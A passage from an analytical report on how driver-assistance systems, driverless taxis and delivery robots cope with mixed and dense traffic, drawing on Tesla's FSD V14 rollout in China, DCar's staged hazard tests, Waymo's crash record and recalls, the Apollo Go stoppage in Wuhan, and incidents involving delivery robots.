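The confusion lasted into August. Tesla's list of 12 markets with subscriptions then omitted China, but its American website still described the software as "available for use" there, according to Electrek's *Tesla denies rumors it's abandoning 'Full Self-Driving' push in China*. These accounts are consistent if the May post included the older software in a limited number of cars. A broad launch in May would be hard to reconcile with the owners who could not find the software, or with what Tesla did in December.

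On 4 December 2026, Tesla began releasing its city-driving feature to eligible cars in batches. AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026), a Reuters report, describes this as the upgrade that enabled urban navigation after the 2025 release was quickly suspended. Reuters could not immediately identify the version, but *64000 元的 FSD V14 入华实况* (2026), from the technology site 爱范儿, matches it to the overseas version V14.3.8.

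Tesla's assisted-driving package in China costs 64,000 yuan (about $9,500) and works only on selected cars with the newer AI4 computer, according to TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026). It handles lane changes, junctions, roundabouts and highway ramps under driver supervision, but drivers must take over at toll stations. It remains a Level 2 system, and TechNode cautions that the rollout does not prove that China has granted the broader approval Musk was seeking.

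### First reports on V14

Bloggers began testing the same night, and many praised how the car moved. The blogger 小特叔叔, quoted in 快科技's *多名博主实测特斯拉FSD V14* (2026), said it passed comfortably through spaces with a few centimetres to spare. On highways and ring roads it accelerated smoothly and kept a steady distance, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉辅助驾驶入华* (2026). 奇闻风向标 praised a decisive left turn across oncoming traffic in *特斯拉FSD V14国内推送 无保护左转精准果断通过* (2026). At complex junctions in Shanghai, 试驾小分队 found that V14 often chose the correct lane and was a clear improvement on V13 (*特斯拉FSD V14上海复杂路口实测，认路能力大幅提升*, 2026).

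The same bloggers reported mistakes with local rules. 小特叔叔 compared the system to an experienced foreign driver who is new to China. The blogger found that the car did not enter turn-waiting areas, did not recognise variable lanes and sometimes strayed into bicycle lanes. It also stopped and waited at a round red light before a right turn, though drivers in China may turn right on such a light if they give way. 凤凰网 attributes the stop to habits from overseas.

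Solid-line crossing is harder to explain. 爱范儿 reports that V14 often crossed solid lines in dense traffic and attributes this to attempts to make faster progress. *FSD V14实测选道错误红绿灯漏识别，本地化适配成重中之重* (smoothY蓝波, 2026) describes another cause. The car repeatedly chose the wrong lane and detected the error only from the arrows on the road. Lane lines commonly turn solid near a junction, so by then the car must either cross one or miss its turn. In that case better route data might help more than a stricter rule about lines, although smoothY蓝波 could not tell whether Tesla's software or Baidu's navigation data was at fault.

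The driver's settings also matter. V14 offers four driving styles, from a slow one named after the sloth to one equivalent to the "Mad Max" style offered abroad. 爱范儿 also reports that in tests by South Korea's expressway operator, the system crossed solid white lines and tried to enter a bus lane when set to an aggressive style. This suggests that the fault is not specific to China and comes partly from how much weight the system gives to making progress.

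V14 was cautious around pedestrians and riders. 63充电中, another blogger quoted by 快科技, said it negotiated well with other cars but waited until everyone on foot had gone. Waiting is lawful on a crossing, but 爱范儿 found that a car that does not edge forward can hardly get through some mixed junctions in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. The extra caution around people may be sensible, since misjudging another driver at low speed usually causes only a dent, while misjudging a pedestrian can be fatal, but it still leaves the car stuck, like the robot in the crowded cafeteria.

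The caution did not always extend to people the car could not yet detect. On one stretch of road, smoothY蓝波's car braked hard three times as two-wheelers emerged from the side. In smoothY蓝波's view, a system with more Chinese data would have slowed down beforehand. Slowing from 40 to 30 kilometres an hour cuts the stopping distance from 21 metres to 13, assuming a response time of half a second and braking of 4 metres per second squared.

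Some of the most widely shared failures were collisions with low objects, unrelated to traffic rules. A Model Y that Chen Zhen was testing shifted itself into reverse on a narrow road and bent a low guardrail. Another owner's car reversed into a low flowerbed while parking. 电动知家's *特斯拉FSD国内正式推送，“上线即翻车”上热搜！* (2026) reports that several bloggers hit low reflective posts at night and that Tesla had not responded.

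爱范儿 links these scrapes to the car's sensors. Current Teslas have no radar or ultrasonic sensors, so they estimate short distances from camera images. Their software divides the space around the car into small blocks and estimates whether each is occupied, without needing to identify the object first. These estimates are less reliable for low, plain objects close to the bumper. V14 is more capable than V13 and attempts such manoeuvres more often, which exposes this weakness.

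These videos don't show how often the system fails. If 10,000 owners each drove through 20 mixed junctions in a weekend, a system that failed once in 1,000 passages would produce 200 failures to film. A system that failed once in 10,000 would still produce 20, enough for a news story. A successful left turn shows that the system can make the turn, but not how often it succeeds. 凤凰网 reports that V14 needed clearly more takeovers in cities than leading Chinese systems, but gives no counts or distances.

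The posters may also be biased or may repeat one another. *小鹏车主实测特斯拉FSD V14，压线变道走公交车道遇复杂路况停车不动* (人间百味集, 2026) is an Xpeng owner's account of a friend's Tesla, which entered bus and bicycle lanes and stopped in complex traffic. It concludes that Xpeng's system suits China better. Among the favourable posts, phrases in 奇闻风向标's closely resemble 63充电中's summary, so the two may not be separate observations.

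### Staged hazards in the DCar tests

In a staged test, researchers can count attempts as well as failures. In July 2025 Dongchedi, a Chinese car platform also known as DCar, published two staged tests with the help of the state broadcaster CCTV. It used closed sections of public road because many assistance systems will not run on a test track, which has no mapped route to follow.

Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* describes a highway test in which 36 models faced up to six hazards. The hazards were a stopped car revealed when the vehicle ahead swerved away, roadworks, a truck jutting into the lane beside roadworks at night, an unlit crashed car at night, an aggressive merge, and a boar crossing the road. Cars passed 44 of 183 runs, or 24%, according to ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025). Some cars missed later hazards because they were damaged,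 and DCar entered only each brand's best performer for some of the harder hazards. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X had the best result, each passing five of the six.

Luck is unlikely to explain Tesla's lead. Both Teslas passed five of the six hazards. If every car had a 24% chance of passing each hazard, a given car would pass at least five only about once in 260 attempts at the full set. Results for a single hazard are much less certain. The Model X drove into the roadworks but avoided the boar, while the Model 3 did the reverse. Aito's cheaper M7 passed the truck test, but its flagship M9 failed it.

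The urban test, with 26 cars and nine hazards, is closer to mixed traffic. Cars passed 103 of 233 runs, or 44%. Three of the hazards involved scooters or pedestrians:

- In one, a scooter left a group of scooters and changed lanes in front of the car. Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* reports that 62% of the cars failed.
- In another, two scooters stopped to let four children cross, and the children, played by mannequins, ran into the road. Eleven cars hit them. The other 58% stopped safely, according to Luo (2025), in *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response*.
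- The last combined a sharp left turn, a scooter crossing ahead and a pedestrian on the far side. Electrek reports no overall rate, but a Denza Z9 ran over the child mannequin and drove on, and a Toyota bZ3X hit both the scooter and the child.

Speeds were generally low, so the cars should have had time to brake. The stopped scooters were a clue that children might be there, much as a stationary bus is in Dhaka. Some cars slowed early, so it was possible to use this clue. The scooter that changed lanes gave less warning, but such lane changes happen every day in Chinese cities, and most of the systems failed to handle it.

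Tesla did well here too, though less consistently. The Model X passed eight of nine hazard tests, the best result, and failed when a car reversed into its path. The Model 3 passed five, only slightly above the average. It avoided one collision at a roundabout by driving into a lane for bicycles and pedestrians.

Musk emphasised that Tesla had achieved the top results "despite having no local training data" (TechNode, 2025). Six months earlier, he had said the company trained on internet videos of Chinese streets, so the claim is accurate only for data from Tesla's own cars in China. The result is still evidence that hazard avoidance can transfer, because a stopped car or a child in the road requires much the same response in Chongqing as in California. The fines were for violations involving bus lanes, arrows and solid lines, where the right response depends on local rules, so a Tesla could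 do well in the DCar tests and still incur seven fines in one drive.

Critics questioned how well DCar had controlled the tests. ChinaEVHome describes complaints that speed and following distance varied between models, and Luo adds allegations of human interference and blocked sensors. A difference in speed could turn a pass into a crash even if the software were the same. With a response time of half a second and braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 62 metres to stop from 100 kilometres an hour and 86 metres from 120.

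DCar replied that conditions were standardised, that each car had one attempt at each hazard, and that the results applied only to those scenarios. But Electrek reports that the Model 3 made a second attempt at the roundabout. A single attempt also cannot distinguish a car that always avoids a hazard from one that avoids it half the time. The urban runs were all in daylight and good weather, which favoured systems that rely on cameras.

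DCar's pass rates are not crash rates, because DCar chose situations in which a crash was likely and used an attentive test driver who let the system continue for longer than an owner should. A test of ordinary driving would add different information. ASEAN CAP's *IVASA Evaluation Protocol for Intelligent Driving* (2026) awards points for tasks such as stop-and-go driving in congestion and then deducts penalty points, so a system can complete a task without getting a full score.

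### When local drivers break the law

The Chinese systems in the DCar tests also routinely broke traffic law. They cut across lane lines at the last moment and stopped on pedestrian crossings, and one would have lost its driver six of twelve licence points at a single junction. Lu Guangquan, a traffic safety specialist interviewed by DCar, attributed such violations to end-to-end systems' heavy reliance on recorded driving. If drivers in the recordings don't give way to vehicles already in a roundabout, the system learns not to give way either.

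The formula for behaviour cloning given earlier has no term for legality, so if 30% of drivers approaching an exit cross a solid line, a model that reproduces their behaviour perfectly will also cross it 30% of the time. More local data would make the model imitate local drivers more accurately, including when they break the law.

A developer can add such a term and train the model to minimise

L + λV

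where L is the average difference from the recorded drivers, V measures violations and λ sets how much they count. With a small λ, the car collects fines. With a large one, it may wait indefinitely at a junction where other drivers edge forward. A single value is unlikely to suit every rule, because departures from the law serve different purposes. Using a closed bus lane only saves the car time, and nobody else depends on it. Creeping into a stream of scooters tells riders that the car intends to go, and they adjust to it.

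A developer therefore has to decide which local habits the system should learn, and how common a habit is doesn't settle the question. Some common habits are dangerous, and others are tolerable only because people compensate for one another. In Level 2 cars, the driver often makes up for what the system hasn't learned. 爱范儿 notes that when V14 waits at a red light where it may turn right, the driver can press the accelerator to make it go. That keeps traffic moving, but it also means that a smooth journey may have depended on the driver's local knowledge.

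### Driver assistance in Indian traffic

A video that circulated in September 2026 appeared to show Tesla's software handling an Indian road crowded with trucks, motorcycles, cars and pedestrians. ClubAlfa's *Il FSD di Tesla nel traffico indiano* (2026) reports that the car, a 2026 Model Y, completed the stretch without incident. But the video shows only the central screen, so viewers cannot see whether the driver braked, steered or pressed the accelerator, or what the screen failed to display. India was also absent from the list of markets Tesla published in May. This single unverified drive suggests at most that the recognition software can display many Indian road users at once.

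Indian buyers more often get simpler features. Mahindra, Tata Motors, Hyundai and other carmakers sell cars there with automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a collision seems imminent, and lane keeping, which steers the car back when it drifts towards a line. Both features rely on assumptions about the space around a car that often don't hold in mixed traffic. The calculations below illustrate the consequences. How often they occur depends on the car's sensors and the thresholds its maker chose.

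Suppose a car is travelling at 40 kilometres an hour when a scooter going 20 moves in 8 metres ahead. The gap is closing at 5.6 metres per second, so the time to collision is 1.4 seconds, and a system set to brake hard below 1.5 seconds would do so. This is a false alarm, because the car could match the scooter's speed within the gap by braking at only 1.9 metres per second squared, and a local driver might just lift off the accelerator and expect the scooter to move on.

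The maker could prevent this alarm by lowering the threshold to 0.8 seconds. But if the object ahead is a stationary pushcart, the car will be only 8.9 metres away when the system reacts. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car would have to decelerate at more than 9 metres per second squared to stop in time, which is close to the limit on a dry road. With the original threshold, about 4.3 would have been enough. With a single time threshold, reducing false alarms for scooters therefore means braking later for stationary objects. A system can do better if it also estimates how hard the car would need to brake and whether the scooter is leaving its path, but to do so it must recognise two-wheelers and predict their movements well.

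Systems can also make the opposite error and miss a two-wheeler. In DCar's test with a lane-changing scooter, 62% of the cars failed at low speed. That rate does not apply to Indian cars, which have different systems and meet scooters in other situations. But the result does show that makers should test for this hazard specifically, because a system that brakes reliably for a stopped car may still miss a rider who enters from the side.

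Dense traffic also causes more false alarms. Suppose a system brakes wrongly in one of every 1,000 close encounters, and its driver faces a real emergency once in 500 hours. On a road with 10 close encounters an hour, the driver will experience about five false alarms for every real emergency. On a road with 200 an hour, the driver will experience about 100. The system is equally accurate on both roads, but the driver has far more reason to switch it off on the busier one.

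Lane keeping is likely to conflict with how people drive around two-wheelers and auto-rickshaws. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres on each side. If the driver moves 60 centimetres to the right to give an auto-rickshaw more room, the wheels are about 25 centimetres from the line. A system that treats this as drift may sound a warning or steer back towards the auto-rickshaw. Such movements are part of normal driving on roads like the one in Chennai described earlier. On a well-marked expressway with little sideways traffic, lane keeping could help a tired driver. A separate switch for it would let drivers turn it off in town and keep automatic braking, which is more useful there.

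To measure the safety benefit in India, researchers would need crash records for similar cars with and without each feature, and the distance driven with it switched on. A feature that prevents 30% of the relevant crashes when active prevents only 15% if it is off for half of drivers' exposure to those crashes. Researchers would also have to count people hurt outside the equipped cars, including riders who hit the back of a car that braked unnecessarily, because two-wheeler riders and pedestrians account for most of India's road deaths.

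## Driverless taxis in dense cities

Unlike an assisted car, a driverless taxi (Level 4) has no driver to press the accelerator when it waits too long at a light, so it has to resolve the situation itself or ask for remote help. Such taxis already carry passengers through busy cities, including San Francisco, where Waymo operates, and Wuhan, where the Chinese internet company Baidu's Apollo Go service grew to cover 3,000 square kilometres, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). These services show that dense city traffic does not always defeat automation. It is harder to tell whether they could cope where scooters fill the road and drivers pay little attention to lanes, because operators choose their roads and publish more about crashes than about blocked traffic.

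### How an operator enters a city

An operator usually begins by mapping the streets. Employees drive the cars manually while sensors record kerbs, lanes, signals and signs. The same drives show how local people behave, so engineers can check the prediction software against that behaviour before it controls a car.

Next, the software drives while a trained employee sits at the wheel and takes over when it makes a mistake. In California, a company must complete this phase before testing without a driver, and must complete driverless testing before applying to open a service. The minimum for light vehicles is 50,000 miles in each phase (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). That is enough to expose clumsy driving but not to establish a crash rate, since an average human driver in Waymo's cities would have about 0.2 injury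 crashes over the same distance.

When California's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2021) issued Waymo a deployment permit, it explained that the permit allows the company to sell rides outside a testing programme. Carrying paying passengers also requires approval from a second state regulator.

The permit covers a limited area, which the company and the regulator expand in stages. Until 21 November 2025, Waymo's permit covered the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north, and mainly the city of Los Angeles in the south, according to CBS News. Operators also add types of road gradually. Waymo opened freeways to public riders in three areas that same month, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, long after it began carrying passengers on city streets.

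### Remote assistance

When a driverless car's software cannot determine how to proceed, it can request help from a remote human agent. Waymo describes this assistance as extra information that helps the car interpret an unusual situation, so the software still does the driving. An agent might confirm, for example, that a lane is closed. Waymo's 2018 application for driverless testing outlined a training course for remote staff, with classroom lessons, emergency procedures, supervised practice and a final assessment. California added its own standards for remote staff in April 2026, according to Sierra Daily News.

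Remote help works better for a car stuck behind a parked truck than for one making its way among scooters. A car and a scooter rider have only a second or two to settle who goes first, and the gap in traffic closes before a remote agent has looked at the scene.

Dense traffic could also make the work expensive. Suppose each request takes an agent one minute, and agents spend only half their time on requests so that cars rarely have to wait. One agent can then serve 30 cars if each sends one request an hour, but only three if each sends ten. At the higher rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars would need more than 300 agents on duty.

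This calculation holds only if cars need help at different times, but one event can stop many of them at once. In San Francisco in December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped where they were.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is 82% fewer, or roughly 180 crashes instead of 1,020 over the distance Waymo drove. The count includes every crash in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside the taxi, regardless of fault.

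To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers take police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the counties where the taxis operate. They leave out freeways and divide by the distance people drove. Since police never record about 32% of injury crashes, by a national estimate, the researchers raise the human rate to compensate. They also weight it to match where the taxis drive. In simplified form,

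benchmark = Σ w_k × (c_k / m_k)

Here c_k is the number of human-driven vehicles in injury crashes in area k, m_k is the distance people drove there, and w_k is the share of Waymo's miles in that area. Suppose the human rate is 8 per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs. If people do 20% of their driving in the centre, their average is 3.2. A taxi fleet that does 75% of its driving there should be compared with a benchmark of 6.5, the average rate for people driving the same mix of streets.

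Waymo's advantage changes in size without the adjustments, but it remains. Without the correction for unrecorded crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%. Crashes in which an airbag went off, for which Waymo makes no such correction, were 82% less common. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, but a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for recent car models.

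An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's taxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the exception, where the taxis crashed more often than human drivers. That result probably rests on few miles, because Waymo opened to the public there only in 2025. The company's newer figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in the city. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately.

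The table gives injury crashes per million miles in each area.

| Area | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

The human rate in San Francisco is more than three times that in Phoenix, while Waymo's is only a fifth higher. Busy streets alone therefore seem to raise the software's rate less than the human rate. The table also shows that the 82% figure depends on the human benchmark as well as the software. Waymo's San Francisco rate would be 90% below the local benchmark but only 66% below the one for Phoenix.

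The comparison is much weaker evidence about mixed traffic. Waymo had 8 injury crashes with motorcycles, compared with about 43 expected at human crash rates, but those 43 made up only 4% of its expected total. The result is encouraging, but it comes from cities where motorcycles are uncommon, while two-wheelers made up most of the traffic in the Chennai recordings.

Waymo's advantage is also smallest in rear-end crashes, which close following would make more common. It had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 169, and these made up almost half of its injury crashes. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, so it is unclear how often another driver ran into the taxi. If many of these crashes followed unexpected braking, they could be far more common on streets where riders keep half a second behind the car ahead.

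An Indian benchmark would also be hard to build. India's two official counts of pedestrian deaths differ widely, and the method requires data on injury crashes and distance driven for each part of a city. Researchers would also have to choose which human drivers to use for comparison, because a driverless taxi in Bengaluru might replace a private car, an auto-rickshaw or a motorcycle taxi, each with a different crash rate.

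### When people override the usual rules

Waymo's best-documented failures of 2026 happened on freeways, which are among the most orderly roads a taxi uses. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who described feeling "utterly helpless" as the taxi went through the cones and sped away from police.

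*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, gives two causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first is a recognition error. The second is a planning error, since a car that detects the cones can still enter the closed lane if it ranks another hazard as more dangerous.

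In June, Waymo updated 3,871 vehicles to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when they might be in one. It also enabled remote staff to do more when a car entered a zone. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

The failures soon returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

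On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere else it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin alongside the two Californian areas. The company also issued a new recall of 4,488 vehicles, but by 30 November its only remedy was keeping them off freeways.

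Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and noted that nobody was hurt, while the DMV described a recurring problem that earlier fixes had not solved (both quoted in Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The same failure returned after a software update meant to fix it, which supports the DMV's view. Calculating how often it happens would require the number of freeway miles driven. The problem could not have shown up in the 82% figure, because that comparison excludes freeways and none of these entries ended in a collision.

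In each case, people had used cones, signs or patrol cars to temporarily override the usual traffic rules. A second recall in November concerned junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand. One Waymo followed an officer's directions, then collided when something briefly obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Federal investigators are also examining why Waymo cars passed stopped school buses, mostly after the company had deployed a fix.

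A driverless taxi in an American city may run for days without meeting an officer who overrides a signal. In many cities with mixed traffic, a constable waves vehicles through red lights every evening, and a shopkeeper may stop them while a cart reverses. A system that needs a separate software update for each kind of exception would need many more updates there.

### Collisions and blocked roads

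A driverless taxi that stops whenever it is unsure may have few collisions and still do harm. In early March, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today notes that such incidents rarely appear in the crash data that companies must report to the federal government.

Waymo counts only crashes that involve contact with its own vehicle. If a scooter rider swerves around a stopped taxi and a truck hits the rider, the crash isn't counted. The human benchmark follows the same rule, but a car that freezes when it finds no safe path, like the robot in the crowded cafeteria, may stop in awkward places more often than a human driver would.

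Emergency officials in California can now order a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Such an order keeps taxis away from a known emergency, but it would not help if the cars could no longer move.

Apollo Go driverless taxis stopped in the road in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57, according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026). 凤凰网 reports that 80 to 100 taxis stopped, many of them on the city's ring roads. It also reports heavy congestion and several crashes in which vehicles ran into the stopped taxis. Police reported no injuries.

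According to 凤凰网, one passenger pressed the emergency button repeatedly, but the system ended each call, and the passenger had to phone the company more than 20 times before anyone answered. Another spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before traffic police arrived to help. A third reached an agent within seconds, opened the door and walked away. The emergency system thus worked for some people, but leaving the car is a poor option in the middle of an expressway.

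凤凰网 attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's servers. Each car then followed its "minimal risk" procedure and stopped where it was. Baidu had still not published a detailed explanation by September. If this account is right, the lost connection caused the failure, not dense traffic, but traffic made the cars' response much more harmful, because stopping in the lane is dangerous on a ring road even though it is reasonable on an empty side street.

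The disruption was also large because the cars all depended on one connection and could fail together, which a hundred human drivers seldom do. If each stopped taxi blocked a lane that normally carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, a hundred of them could hold up as many as 100,000 vehicles in an hour without adding any injuries to the crash record. A draft national standard completed in June would require a car that loses its connection or remote help to handle such a situation with its own software.

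By mid-2026 Apollo Go's taxis had covered more than 240 million kilometres (about 150 million miles) without a driver across all its cities, just over half of Waymo's total. FintecDaily lists few collisions in Wuhan. In July 2024 a taxi had a minor collision with a pedestrian who was crossing on red, and several taxis stalled and caused congestion. In August a map fault led the company to suspend service. The list covers only publicised incidents, so it cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. To compare Apollo Go with local drivers, as Waymo does for its own taxis, researchers would need complete injury counts for the taxis, and police records and distances driven for Wuhan's human drivers.

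Smaller services have had worse collisions. The Chinese company Hello began a robotaxi trial in Zhuzhou in August 2025. In November one of its cars failed to stop immediately after a collision, and in December another trapped a pedestrian underneath. Hello then suspended the service. A large operator's record therefore does not reliably predict how a new one will perform, even in the same country.

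### Singapore, the Gulf and Tokyo

Two other Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, each passed 1,000 vehicles in 2026, according to FintecDaily. Their services provide different amounts of evidence about driving in mixed traffic. In Chinese cities, Pony.ai's taxis share junctions with large numbers of electric bicycles and scooters, as Apollo Go's do. In Singapore, where Pony.ai is also working, motorcyclists filter between queues, but most drivers keep to marked lanes and the authorities enforce the rules strictly. WeRide's taxis in the Gulf use wide roads where most of the traffic is cars. Years of safe driving there would be good evidence that the taxis can handle heat, dust and fast arterial roads, but weak evidence that they can handle dense scooter traffic.

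Public figures for both companies mostly cover fleet sizes and launches. A fleet of 1,000 cars shows that a company can finance and maintain them and that regulators have allowed them on the road, but fleet size doesn't measure how often the cars hurt someone, how long they block a lane, or how often a remote agent has to help.

Tokyo could be a more informative test. Waymo listed it among more than 20 additional cities where it was preparing ride-hailing services in 2026, but none of the miles in the company's crash comparison come from there. Tokyo is extremely dense, and on many back streets cars, cyclists and pedestrians share a narrow space without a pavement, but most road users follow posted rules. A driverless service that worked well there would show that the software can handle crowded, narrow streets. If it then struggled in a city of similar density where riders ignore lanes,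 informal norms would be a more likely cause than density.

### What choosing the roads does to the record

Operators decide where their taxis go, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's weighted benchmark partly corrects for this by comparing taxis in a dangerous district with human drivers there. It cannot correct for smaller route choices, such as a taxi avoiding an awkward turn two streets away. It also does not adjust for the time of day, because the figures for human driving are annual averages.

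Even a perfect benchmark would apply only to the roads in the service area. Suppose a driverless taxi has 0.5 injury crashes per million miles on ordinary streets and 5 on market streets, while human drivers have 2 and 4. If 98% of the taxi's driving is on ordinary streets, it has 71% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have on the same mix of roads. If half its driving is on market streets, the advantage shrinks to 8%. On market streets alone, it has 25% more injury crashes than human drivers. The 71% figure, though accurate, would therefore overstate the taxi's safety in a city made up mostly of market streets.

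Waymo's crash record gives some reason to think that its safety does not depend only on choosing easy roads. In their first 71.1 million miles, its cars were in 34 crashes in which an airbag went off, a rate of 0.48 per million miles. By June 2026, when they had driven almost four times as far, the rate had fallen to 0.29. If easy roads explained the early rate, it should have risen as the service expanded, unless the software improved quickly enough to offset the harder roads. Both the software and the mix of cities changed over that period, so the figures don't show how much each affected the rate.

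China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months and had restored them by July, according to San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, but on a narrower range of roads than before the stoppage. It ran mainly in outlying districts with simpler roads and avoided the crowded commercial centre. Some customers completed trips without trouble, while others in the Caidian district waited a long time without getting a car. The restriction is a sensible precaution and probably makes another stoppage less disruptive, but a good safety record under it would be weak evidence of how the taxis would handle the streets they now avoid.

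## Delivery robots and driverless vans

Pavement delivery robots are small wheeled boxes that carry meals and groceries at walking pace. Starship Technologies, Serve Robotics, Coco Robotics and Avride operate them in American cities or on campuses, and Starship also operates in Europe. The robots' software has the same basic job as a driverless taxi's, but pavements have no lanes and hardly any formal rules of priority. People pass within centimetres, stop without warning and sometimes bend down to look at the machine. Pavements may be broken, full of traders' stalls or missing altogether.

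### Low speed and close contact

Avride's robot weighs about 150 pounds (68 kilograms), according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026). Serve and Coco told CBS News that their robots in Chicago cannot exceed 5 miles (8 kilometres) an hour. A robot with that weight and speed has about 170 joules of kinetic energy, while a 1,500-kilogram car at 30 kilometres an hour has about 52,000, roughly 300 times as much. If the robot hit a standing 70-kilogram person and the two moved off together, the person's speed would change by about 4 kilometres an hour, compared with about 29 for the car. The impact itself is unlikely to kill anyone, though a frail person could break a hip in the fall.

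A delivery robot moves slowly, but it can still cause harm by blocking the pavement. Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide stops in the middle of a pavement 1.8 metres wide. It leaves 60 centimetres on each side, which is enough for most walkers but not for a wheelchair 70 centimetres wide. If it stopped against the wall instead, the wheelchair would have 1.2 metres. The harm also grows with the number of people passing. A robot that stands still for ten minutes gets in the way of 10 people on a street where one person passes each minute, and 300 people where 30 pass each minute.

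### Collisions and falls

In April 2026, an Avride robot delivering for Uber bumped into a pedestrian, Li Gordon-Washington, from behind at a Philadelphia street corner, then moved toward her once or twice more. Her only injury was a scratch. Avride told the Inquirer that the robot was completing a turn it had already begun, and that the company had taken steps to make similar incidents less likely.

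Delivery robots from Serve and Coco each shattered a glass bus shelter in Chicago within a few days of each other in March 2026, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. Both companies cleared the glass and began investigations. Coco said its crash was the first of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries. Neither company had given a cause, but cameras and lidar have trouble detecting clear glass and may register whatever is behind it. The two crashes may also have had different causes. CBS News had earlier reported that Serve's robots routinely drove themselves, unlike Coco's, so a remote driver may have been steering Coco's robot.

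A stationary robot can also hurt people. In autumn 2025, a 33-year-old man in Chicago tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve said the man had walked away with no visible marks, but later processed a claim for him.

In the worst documented case, a Starship delivery robot in Tallinn entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light at about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026. A bus driver braked sharply and hit it, and standing passengers fell. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* cites the municipal bus company's figure of up to nine injured. The robot's low weight and speed did not protect these passengers, because the bus's braking caused their falls.

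Starship attributed the misread signal to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. It routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. This explains why the robot set off, but not why it continued in front of an approaching bus. The bus company alleged that the robot left the scene before police came, while Starship said its data showed the robot waiting for several minutes at a safe spot beside the road. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) also describes a collision in the city in April 2020, when a robot struck the wheel of a turning bus and nobody was hurt.

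To cross a 12-metre road without relying on a signal, a delivery robot has to detect cars almost 100 metres away. At 4 miles an hour, the crossing takes 6.7 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 93 metres. Even other automated vehicles can be a hazard. On 27 December 2024, a Waymo taxi and a Serve robot collided at a junction in West Hollywood, according to the AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics*.

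Other reports of injury are less certain. A 73-year-old woman in Arizona is suing Starship over a robot that allegedly knocked her down and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up (Wilkins, 2026, *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*). A New Jersey man plans to sue Uber over a robot that he says hit him while he was cycling (Cortright, 2026, *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*). OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026) lists a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone, but AI wrote that summary, and the attached explanation states that no harm had yet occurred.

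### When stopping causes the problem

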